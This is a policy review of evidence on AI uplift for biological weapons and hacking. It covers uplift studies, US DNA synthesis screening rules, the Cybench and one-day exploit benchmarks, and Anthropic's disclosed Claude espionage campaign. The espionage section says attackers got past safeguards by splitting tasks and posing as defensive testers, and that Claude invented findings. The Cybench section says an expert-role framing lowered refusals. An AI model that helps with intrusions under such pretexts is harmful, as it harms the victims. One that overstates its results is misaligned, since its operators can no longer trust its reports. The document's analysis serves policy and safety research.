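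Part of this disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues begin their conclusion with Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which places the burden on people who warn of danger. A commenter on the reposted essay argued instead that even a flawed study justified temporary regulation while researchers did better ones. Neither rule suits every decision, because a chatbot filter requires less evidence than a permanent ban.

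The dispute has continued despite better studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October 2025 update to an international scientific review, still called the evidence "limited and contested" and noted that many studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated.

### Can instructions replace experience?

The most durable sceptical argument is that making a weapon depends on physical work. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They offer this as reassurance, but one of their two sources is Senate testimony in which Esvelt warned about the spread of pandemic agents. If AI gave the same ability to one person in a hundred thousand, about 80,000 more people would have it.

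In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, uses a Soviet example to argue that some knowledge belongs to teams and institutions, so no individual could get all of it from a document or a chatbot. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there received detailed protocols and samples but needed five years to produce it. They succeeded only after the original scientists came to work with them, and they spent much of the remaining time adapting the process to local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a beginner can't tell when a chatbot's instructions are wrong, which fits what happened to many participants in Active Site's trial.

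Her example is strong evidence about state weapons programmes, which have to produce a standard weapon in quantity. It is weaker evidence about a small group that wants to release a contagious agent and doesn't need a reliable arsenal. The Soviet staff also had nothing like a chatbot to consult when a step failed, so their five years can't show how much faster they would have been with one.

*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), the June version of a RAND paper, disputed the argument. Brent and McKelvey held that people can put the important steps of a technical project into words, and that language models can therefore teach them. To test this, they questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recreating a virus, which in their view refuted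 recent claims that current models posed minimal risk.

The test has the weakness criticised in the 2023 essay. No novices took part, nobody carried out the instructions, and there was no comparison with the internet. Brent and McKelvey showed that models could describe the steps, but Peppin and colleagues had asked whether such descriptions lead to harm. The two papers cover models released little more than a year apart and reach opposite conclusions, mainly because the two teams disagree about what counts as evidence of risk. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, agrees with RAND and lists help in replacing "previously tacit knowledge" as part of the most immediate danger from AI.

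Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who is sceptical of the risk claims, argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors. Her earlier article, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. This record is a good reason to think the risk was low before AI, but with so few attacks, the risk could double without anyone noticing for decades.

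### Results that outsiders cannot check

In 2023, the best evidence that chatbots were dangerous was the hardest to inspect. The essay asked whether the experts who had spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's models had spent as long searching the internet. Anthropic did not say in its published account.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers and the technical obstacles they face confidential to prevent misuse, and that direct testing is often illegal because it is dangerous. But Ho and Berg found that companies also withheld details that would not help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores on a test or how hard the testers had tried to get the model's best performance.

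Secrecy should make people doubt reassurances as well as warnings, though sceptics usually cite it only against warnings. Ho and Berg point out that a developer may have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger means extra work and restrictions. They would put more trust in government bodies and independent testers. Active Site's trial avoided the need for secrecy by using harmless tasks, so it could publish its methods and results in detail.

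### Funders and authors

*Propaganda or Science* ends by suggesting that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, either funded experiments without noticing that they couldn't answer the question or wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured. Most of the organisations behind the relevant citations had received grants from the foundation, including about $1.4 million for SecureBio, at least $4 million for the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

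Esvelt discloses in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) that he co-founded SecureBio and previously worked with Anthropic on evaluations. The MIT exercise, the VCT and some of Anthropic's early testing therefore come from a fairly small group of people, and a policymaker shouldn't count them as three independent warnings.

Two results contradict the stronger accusation, that such research would always find danger. In the same 2025 paper, Esvelt included a comparison group, and the biologists who used a chatbot did slightly worse than those who did not, though the difference was not significant. SecureBio staff also helped design Active Site's trial, whose main result was null.

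Sceptics have interests as well. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has 13 authors, four of whom worked for Cohere or Mistral, which release open-weight models and would have to comply with any restrictions. Mistral was also one of the four developers for which Ho and Berg found no published information about biological testing. The National Academies received money for their report from the Defense Department and the Army Research Office. Ho and Berg thank two SecureBio scientists for comments. Nearly everyone in a field this small has some connection, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the important studies, but not to ignore the existing ones.

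### How the reviews enter arguments about controls

Only the 2023 essay had appeared before Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could not have relied on most of these reviews. Scepticism about the evidence also did not always lead to opposition to new rules. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote both *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and the California working group's report that informed SB 53.

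*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the biotechnology commission with finding no meaningful increase in risk "as of late 2024". The commission reported this in January 2024, and the later date matches Peppin and colleagues' paper. The mistake gives an academic review the authority of a government body and makes the government's view look almost a year more recent than it was. *The AI Risk Spectrum* doesn't use the finding to oppose controls, but others easily could.

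The reviewers' own recommendations differ a good deal.

| Reviewer | Recommendation | Opposes restrictions on AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| *Propaganda or Science* | Don't outlaw open models without evidence that they add to the danger | Yes, on the evidence of 2023 |
| Peppin and colleagues | Study the whole path to an attack and concentrate on biological tools | Only mandatory tests that lack a sound basis |
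| National Academies | Monitor data and abilities, with checks triggered in advance | No |
| Ho and Berg | Keep precautionary safeguards and develop harder tests | No |
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Strengthen export controls and weapons inspections | Yes, as a first response |

Peppin and colleagues come closest to a usable objection when they discuss computing thresholds. They note that biological tools need far less computing power than general chatbots, and that a developer could avoid the "biological model" category by changing the mix of training data. These points count against the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, and would hold even if such tools were very dangerous. *Virologist Opinions*, an article on how virologists view AI governance, adds that poorly designed rules could hold back useful research without reducing the risk much.

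Ben Ouagrham-Gormley prefers export controls because, in her view, they force a secret programme to buy equipment from several sources, and the parts may not work well together. The National Academies likewise regard screening DNA orders as an important checkpoint, because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody produces it. But their committee found that AI tools could already design toxins that might evade screening, and it called for research into better methods.

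## Mandatory screening of DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA online from companies that make and ship it. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes this as the routine at responsible suppliers, including Ansa Biotechnologies, which he runs. Although screening controls materials rather than AI models, the heads of several AI companies cited a result about models and virologists when they asked Congress in 2026 to make screening compulsory.

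### Two decades of voluntary screening

Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software that DNA suppliers could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. That same year, 13 years before ChatGPT appeared, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) gave the official aim as reducing the risk that "individuals with ill intent" would exploit commercial DNA synthesis.

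The guidance was not binding. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about a later version, "Adherence is voluntary."

AI became part of the official case for screening DNA orders in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. A government explanation quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls* refers to risks "potentially made worse by AI". Most suppliers already screened their orders by then. The White House presented its science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) as a way to manage AI risks. Under the framework, anyone spending federal life-science money would have to buy DNA from suppliers that followed it. The framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied, and it did not cover private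 purchases.

The first parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. He had already revoked Biden's AI order, which had produced the framework, but the idea of screening survived in his own order on the safety of biological research.

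### The open letter of June 2026

An open letter calling for mandatory screening appeared on 3 June 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names the organisers as two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Nobel Prize-winning protein designer David Baker. The heads of two companies that make synthetic DNA also signed.

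The signatories wrote that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions" about technical laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They did not name a test, but the description fits the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed virology experiments. Their wording is more accurate than much of the press coverage of that test, because it makes clear that the models only answered questions.

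They called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". That was a fair description, because in the laboratory trial four months earlier, AI had given novices no significant advantage on the core tasks. They also saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that had kept bad actors from biological weapons would "meaningfully erode" in the future. They gave no date or probability, so the forecast is modest but hard to prove wrong. It assumes that lack of knowledge was one of the things holding attackers back, which some sceptics dispute.

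The signatories wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", since scientists and governments had for decades recognised the case for it. They presented the pace of AI progress mainly as a reason to act quickly.

Some of this care disappeared when others cited the letter. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* (the full headline adds that tech leaders want Congress to act) accurately reports the letter's comparison with virologists in its text, but its headline refers to amateurs and coaching, which the letter doesn't mention. The article also quotes the sentence about eroding barriers without the one about mixed evidence.

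Senator Jon Ossoff made the same omission three weeks later, when he asked the White House science office why its replacement framework was more than 300 days late. He also wrote that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid" (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). AI can help design a sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule. His complaint about the delay was sound even without this claim.

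### The December 2025 hearing

A House subcommittee discussed screening six months before the letter, at its hearing on AI and biology on 17 December 2025. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins cited the virology benchmark in her testimony. Representative Russ Fulcher asked her which parts of Trump's order on biological research had the best chance of stopping threats. According to excerpts published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, she pointed to the order's call for legislation to make screening mandatory nationwide, which she said Congress could advance, and did not mention the benchmark.

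The other excerpts are mostly about detection. Representative Diana Harshbarger asked about early signs of AI-enabled misuse, and a witness named McKnight described software that assesses whether DNA from places such as airports has been engineered. The hearing covered both AI and DNA screening, but the published exchanges contain no estimate of how much AI increases the need for screening.

### Testing the screening software

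A study by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2025, provides more direct evidence about screening. The researchers used AI to redesign proteins and checked whether suppliers' screening software would still flag the sequences. The software missed some of them. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the researchers ran the tests entirely on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and that screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

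The study shows that a legal duty to screen could lose some of its value if suppliers never had to update their software, though it didn't measure uplift. Gammack similarly writes that participation must become mandatory and that the technology must also improve.

Ossoff cited the study too, but described it as showing that AI can design proteins that "emulate the composition" of known dangerous sequences. That is nearly the opposite of the problem. Software that looks for known threats should do well against a close copy, but it has more trouble with an unfamiliar-looking sequence that might still have the same function.

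### A bill in Congress and a federal policy

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing biosecurity tools. In the press statement quoted there, Cotton refers to "bad actors or dangerous pathogens" and doesn't mention AI.

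Screening already had support from both parties. The advocacy group ARI (2026) lists a letter from five Republicans and five Democrats asking the White House for mandatory standards, and notes that screening appears in both the AI Action Plan and the America First Agenda. The open letter had asked Congress to act "this session", but by 12 November 2026 neither S. 3741 nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* now proposes merging the two bills and passing the result early in the next Congress.

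The White House acted first. On 5 November, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order, it issued a national policy on screening that comes fully into force in October 2027. People and institutions that receive federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must do the following:

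- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified
- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and make them ineligible for up to five years, and it can count against the whole institution.

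| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Biden's order on AI | Trump's order on biological research | Senate bill |
| Who has to comply | Buyers using federal life-science money | Recipients of federal life-science money | Suppliers |
| Who checks the screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST | Commerce would write the rules |
| Position in mid-November 2026 | Replaced | Phased in until October 2027 | Pending |

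*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes the policy as coming amid growing worry that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. But neither 王 nor the Nuclear Threat Initiative mentions an AI test result among the government's reasons. Both accounts are summaries, so the official text may still cite one. The only argument the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports from the preamble is economic: responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

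### Cost, coverage and evasion

The economic argument also predates the AI results. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Software can handle most orders, but near matches take up a highly paid employee's time. She proposed requiring all federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, which would make screening a commercial advantage. The 2026 policy imposes essentially this requirement.

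The policy doesn't help with suppliers that sell only to private customers, since they can still save money by not screening. Gammack worries that they will win orders from suppliers that screen. The policy also doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and a lone attacker would be unlikely to have a federal grant. It protects against such a person only if suppliers choose to screen everyone because they already have to screen some customers.

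The policy received "tempered praise", according to the description of Phie Jacobs' *Science* report in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance real progress, as 王 reports, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for all the work it must do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague. He warned that a determined buyer might spread purchases across suppliers so that none of them saw the danger. Records might help investigators trace such a buyer afterwards, and perhaps deter some people, but they would not necessarily stop the orders.

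Gronvall raised broader objections. The policy applies only in the United States, it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She still considers screening necessary, but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about other countries, and argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

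Even much wider coverage would leave gaps. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If nearly a fifth of suppliers still didn't screen, an attacker who knew which ones could order from them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

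*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes an older argument against regulating at all, that rules take a long time to write and are hard to change as technology develops. It prefers voluntary guidelines. The rollout of a stricter federal standard, due on 13 October 2026, gave this argument some support. The standard was to require suppliers to flag sequences by function as well as by similarity, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported 11 days beforehand that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply it. But voluntary guidelines can also go out of date, and they do nothing about companies that ignore them.

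### How much the case depends on AI

AI changes how valuable screening is, but the basic case for screening doesn't depend on AI uplift. People could already rebuild a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and government guidance and Gronvall's proposal both came before the first uplift studies of chatbots.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 serious attempts at a biological attack would succeed without screening, and that screening would stop half of those successes. Screening would then prevent 0.5 attacks per 100 attempts. If AI doubled the success rate to 2 in 100, the same screening would prevent one attack per 100 attempts and justify twice the expense. But if AI also helped attackers evade the screening software, so that it stopped only a quarter of the successes, screening would again prevent only 0.5 attacks per 100 attempts. The virology scores are only indirect evidence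 about the success rate, and Microsoft's test is evidence about the share of successes that screening stops, but neither provides a number for this calculation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected mandatory screening and stronger safeguards on AI models to reduce epidemic risk together, so the expected drop can't be credited to screening alone.

This uncertainty matters less for screening than for restrictions on models, which helps explain who signed the open letter. The signatories include Esvelt, a co-author of the MIT classroom exercise, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. People who think chatbots are spreading dangerous knowledge have good reason to want tighter control of materials, and those who think the physical work was always the hard part already have a reason to look at materials before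 models. Both groups can support screening without agreeing on whether a company may publish a model's files or what a chatbot should refuse to answer.

The proposal is also convenient for many of the people who endorsed it. AI companies would bear little of the cost of a rule for DNA suppliers, and suppliers that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do the same. Hopkins says industry support has helped give screening political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Having NIST itself test the screening software, as the November policy requires, would offer some protection, provided Congress funds the testing.

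## Capture-the-flag scores in arguments about AI hacking

An attacker needs little more than a computer and a network connection, so hacking has no step like a DNA order that a supplier could check. Policy arguments about AI and hacking therefore mostly concern what models can do and who can use them. From 2023 to 2025, much of the public evidence came from capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which a model looks for a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a real espionage campaign, and a House hearing covered the campaign five weeks later. The campaign involved much that no exercise includes, but outsiders could check far less of the evidence than they could for CTFs.

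### How Cybench tests an agent

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI encouraged the development of benchmarks for cyber risk. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) presents one from Stanford University, with 40 tasks taken from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, web security and digital forensics.

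The benchmark tests an AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it take actions. The agent gets a short description of the goal, some files and a computer with security tools. In each round, the model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns the result. In the main test, an agent had one attempt of up to 15 rounds and was given only its original instructions and the last three rounds. It scored 1 if it produced the hidden string and 0 otherwise.

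Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The first team's time is a demanding standard because other teams took longer and some may never have finished.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks of the eight models, 7 of 40 (17.5%). GPT-4o solved 5, and the weakest model solved 2. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less, but no model solved any that had taken longer. Scores were higher when the tasks were broken into smaller questions. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but found the final string in only 10% of the tasks.

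The test conditions also affected the scores. GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5% with three attempts instead of one, but fell to 10% when the researchers changed how it controlled the computer. Some models refused to take part in early trials. After the researchers told the agent that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge, only two Claude models refused on ethical grounds.

### What the puzzles leave out

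Every CTF system contains a deliberate flaw, and the Cybench team checked that each task had a working solution. There is therefore always something for the agent to find, and the hidden string confirms when it has succeeded. A real intruder may spend days on a system with no usable flaw. No defender watches a Cybench machine for odd behaviour, cuts the connection or repairs the flaw during the attempt. The agent also doesn't have to choose a victim, turn access into money as a criminal would, or recognise which files matter as a spy would.

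Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a CTF typically tests one skill, while a real attack may combine several flaws. They argue that well-chosen tasks can still be good proxies for real hacking, and some of their tasks use flaws found in real software. Their argument is reasonable for technical skill, but it doesn't account for defenders or the choice of target.

Some differences make a CTF harder than a real attack. A real attacker can let an agent run for much longer than 15 rounds and correct it when it goes wrong. Real targets may also be easier than puzzles written to challenge professionals, because many organisations are slow to repair publicly known flaws. At the December 2025 hearing, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited an industry report on this (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In the report, organisations fully repaired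 only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers began mass exploitation of known flaws in a median of five days.

### Low scores and rising scores

The Cybench team cited agents' low scores to justify publishing the benchmark and its agent's code. It argued that any added risk would be minimal because current agents could not complete difficult tasks and similar tools were already public. The scores supported this view for the models available at the time, but the team conceded that the release might speed up the development of stronger agents.

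Companies asking for government action have relied on the trend instead. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a post summarising its investigation, refers to evaluations "showing cyber capabilities doubling in six months". The post doesn't name the evaluations or explain what doubled. A score that doubles from 20% to 40% and again to 80% can't double a third time, whereas the length of the tasks a model can finish could keep doubling. A forecast would need to specify which measure it uses.

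Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. In his written testimony for the December hearing, he said that models could not complete most basic cybersecurity tasks two years earlier, began to do so reliably in 2024, and by 2025 were beating humans in some head-to-head competitions. Cybench roughly supports his account of 2024 if "basic" means tasks that the fastest team solved within 11 minutes, although "reliably" seems too strong. His claim about 2025 is harder to check because he gave no scores and did not name the competitions.

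Graham wanted Congress to give permanent legal backing to model testing by CAISI, the federal testing body. The trend supports his request fairly well, because officials have good reason to keep measuring an ability that is changing quickly. Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro had played a similar part in California's debate over SB 53.

### The 87% figure

Four months before Cybench came out, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) objected in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that capture-the-flag exercises were toy problems. The University of Illinois team instead tested agents on 15 flaws in real software, which it ran in an isolated environment. These were one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are already public but that a system's owner has not yet repaired. The agent normally received the public description of the flaw.

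| What GPT-4 did | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw in at least one of five tries, with the description | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| The same, for flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Average success per try, with the description | 40% |
| Identified the right flaw without the description | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Exploited the flaw without the description | 1 of 15 (7%) |

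The headline success rate of 87% is for five tries at each flaw, and the rate for a single try is less than half as high. An attacker might not mind making several tries at about $3.52 each, but every failure against a real organisation could alert someone. The sample was also small. With 13 successes out of 15 flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. That interval assumes the flaws were a random sample, but the researchers left out closed-source software and any flaw they could not reproduce.

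The drop from 87% to 7% matters more for policy because it suggests that GPT-4 was much better at using a published flaw than at finding and exploiting one on its own. This strengthens the case for fixing known flaws quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could break into a system with no known flaws.

Fang and colleagues contrast the 87% with 0% for GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two widely used security scanners. They did not test Claude or Gemini. The comparison with the scanners is of little use, because the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws and, as they point out, the scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously. They estimate that the agent cost $8.80 per success, compared with $25 for a human expert. The $25 assumes that an expert would take half an hour at $50 an hour, which they did not check by timing anyone.

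Later accounts omit some of these details. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% figure and says that "commercial" scanners scored 0%, although both scanners were open-source. Its summary of the study doesn't mention the five tries or the drop to 7%, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 usually found the vulnerabilities itself.

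The Illinois researchers withheld their agent's instructions from the public version for ethical reasons but offered them on request. The Cybench team knew of this choice but published its own agent's instructions, arguing that secrecy can make results impossible to reproduce. Both positions are defensible, but policymakers should probably give more weight to results that outsiders can rerun.

### Whether AI helps people hack

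Agent tests don't measure how much a model helps a human hacker, and much less evidence on this has been published for hacking than for biology. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a collection of hacking tests from August 2024, reports one experiment in which novices and experts first attempted an attack exercise with only the internet, then a different exercise with a language model as well. Their speed in completing the phases did not differ significantly between the two exercises (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). No novice finished all four phases within an hour, with or without the model.

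Everyone used the model in the second exercise, so practice may have made it look more helpful, or the second exercise may have been harder and made it look less helpful. The report warns that nobody can draw sound conclusions about what caused the differences it observed. Like the early biology studies, the experiment did not find an effect but did not rule one out.

A later study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), reports on only one main participant, the researcher herself. She had a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience, and she solved four of five competition challenges with an AI security tool. She failed the challenge that the fewest competitors solved, one out of four. The study shows that one technically educated beginner could do well with AI, but she did not attempt the same challenges without it, so it is unclear how much of her success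 came from the tool.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025), attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology and chemical companies, banks and government agencies in several countries, and broke into "a handful".

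Anthropic said that people chose the targets, and Claude then examined the targets' networks, looked for flaws, used some of them to get in, and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be doing defensive testing. This is fairly easy to believe, because most models in Cybench took part rather than refusing once they were given a similar explanation, which in that case was true.

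Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but described that work in different ways. In the full report, the figure refers to "tactical" work. In the summary post, it covers the whole campaign, and Graham told the House that it was a share of the work that previously required humans. The tactical version is the narrowest because it leaves out choosing targets and deciding whether to go ahead. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain how it measured the share of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share in that example would be about 1% to 14%.

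Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Human operators approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. According to the summary post, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and Graham told the House that they had used no fundamentally new techniques.

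Anthropic's broadest conclusion was that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this one. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the attackers had state backing and built their own system for directing Claude. Graham more carefully testified that the attack showed models could give uplift to "dedicated, sophisticated groups".

### What outside experts doubted

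According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another security specialist, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do.

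A column in SC Media, written less than a day after the report, noted that disclosures of state espionage usually involve coordination with government agencies, statements from victims and analysis by independent researchers. Graham later answered part of this when he told the House that Anthropic had worked with the authorities, notified the affected organisations and taken steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. His reasons for blaming China included the attackers' network infrastructure, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese day and national holidays. The notifications and any shared indicators would help the recipients, but the public still had to rely on Anthropic's account.

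The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its summary post, which had said that Claude made "thousands of requests per second". The corrected post said Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is faster than a person could type, but any automated scanner can match it, so speed alone cannot show that the AI was making the decisions.

Card's accusation has some basis, since the report presents Claude as highly capable and advises security teams to use AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that spies had misused Claude for up to two weeks before it noticed, which is not obviously good advertising.

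### How an incident differs from a score

The campaign included much of what a CTF leaves out. Its targets were real organisations, some of their systems may have had no usable flaw, and people had to decide which information was worth stealing. A few successful break-ins under those conditions are better evidence that AI can contribute to a real attack than any Cybench score.

Like other records of misuse, the campaign is much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed or how much AI adds, because Anthropic could see only the use of its own models and could not compare the spies with equally skilled ones working without Claude. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, mentioned at the hearing that Chinese attackers had broken into Google in 2009 as part of a campaign against 25 companies, so espionage on roughly this scale was possible long before language models. Language models have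 probably changed how much labour it takes. Graham's preliminary estimate, based on logs rather than a measured comparison, was that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team.

Other researchers can repeat a benchmark with another model to see whether the result holds, but they cannot rerun the espionage campaign, and the logs belong to the company that reported it. Hansen provided some independent evidence of a broader trend, saying that Google had seen attackers use malicious software that calls on a language model while it runs. He wrote in his prepared statement that they were "experimenting with" it in live operations, but said in his spoken one that they were "deploying" it. He called the development "still nascent" in both.

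### The December 2025 hearing

Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security discussed the campaign on 17 December, the same day as the House hearing on AI and biology. The letter inviting Anthropic to testify (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) relied mainly on the company's own report, so one of the main witnesses was also the letter's main source. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described the operation more cautiously than Anthropic's report did, calling it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

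Lawmakers at the hearing were somewhat less cautious. Representative Josh Brecheen said that complex attacks could now proceed with "little to no human interaction", although Graham's written testimony said that this one had needed a human operator at several decision points. Representative Seth Magaziner called it the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Anthropic had described the targets as global, and Graham's testimony referred to "foreign governments and global companies", which may include American firms. Lee later wrote of about 30 "US targets" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, while IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* referred to "global organizations".

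The best-supported request was for companies and the government to share threat information more quickly. The case for it assumes only that attackers try the same methods on more than one company, and it would hold even if Claude had done half as much of the work as Anthropic said. Representative Shri Thanedar asked about renewing a 2015 law, due to expire on 30 January 2026, that protects companies when they share such information. Coates and Hansen both supported renewal. Axios reported that Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, might form a working group.

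The campaign was a weaker argument for testing models before release. Anthropic and CAISI already tested Claude models, but Anthropic caught the spies by monitoring how they used Claude. A test could have shown that the model was capable of such attacks, but it would not have identified the spies.

Magaziner wanted minimum standards for safeguards and suggested that a model should flag anyone who asks it to find weaknesses in a system. Security staff make such requests every day, so a strict version of his rule would also obstruct defenders. Hansen answered the question about standards by describing Google's voluntary framework. Representative Morgan Luttrell drew the opposite lesson from the same incident, saying that the technology was moving too fast for Congress to regulate and that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down.

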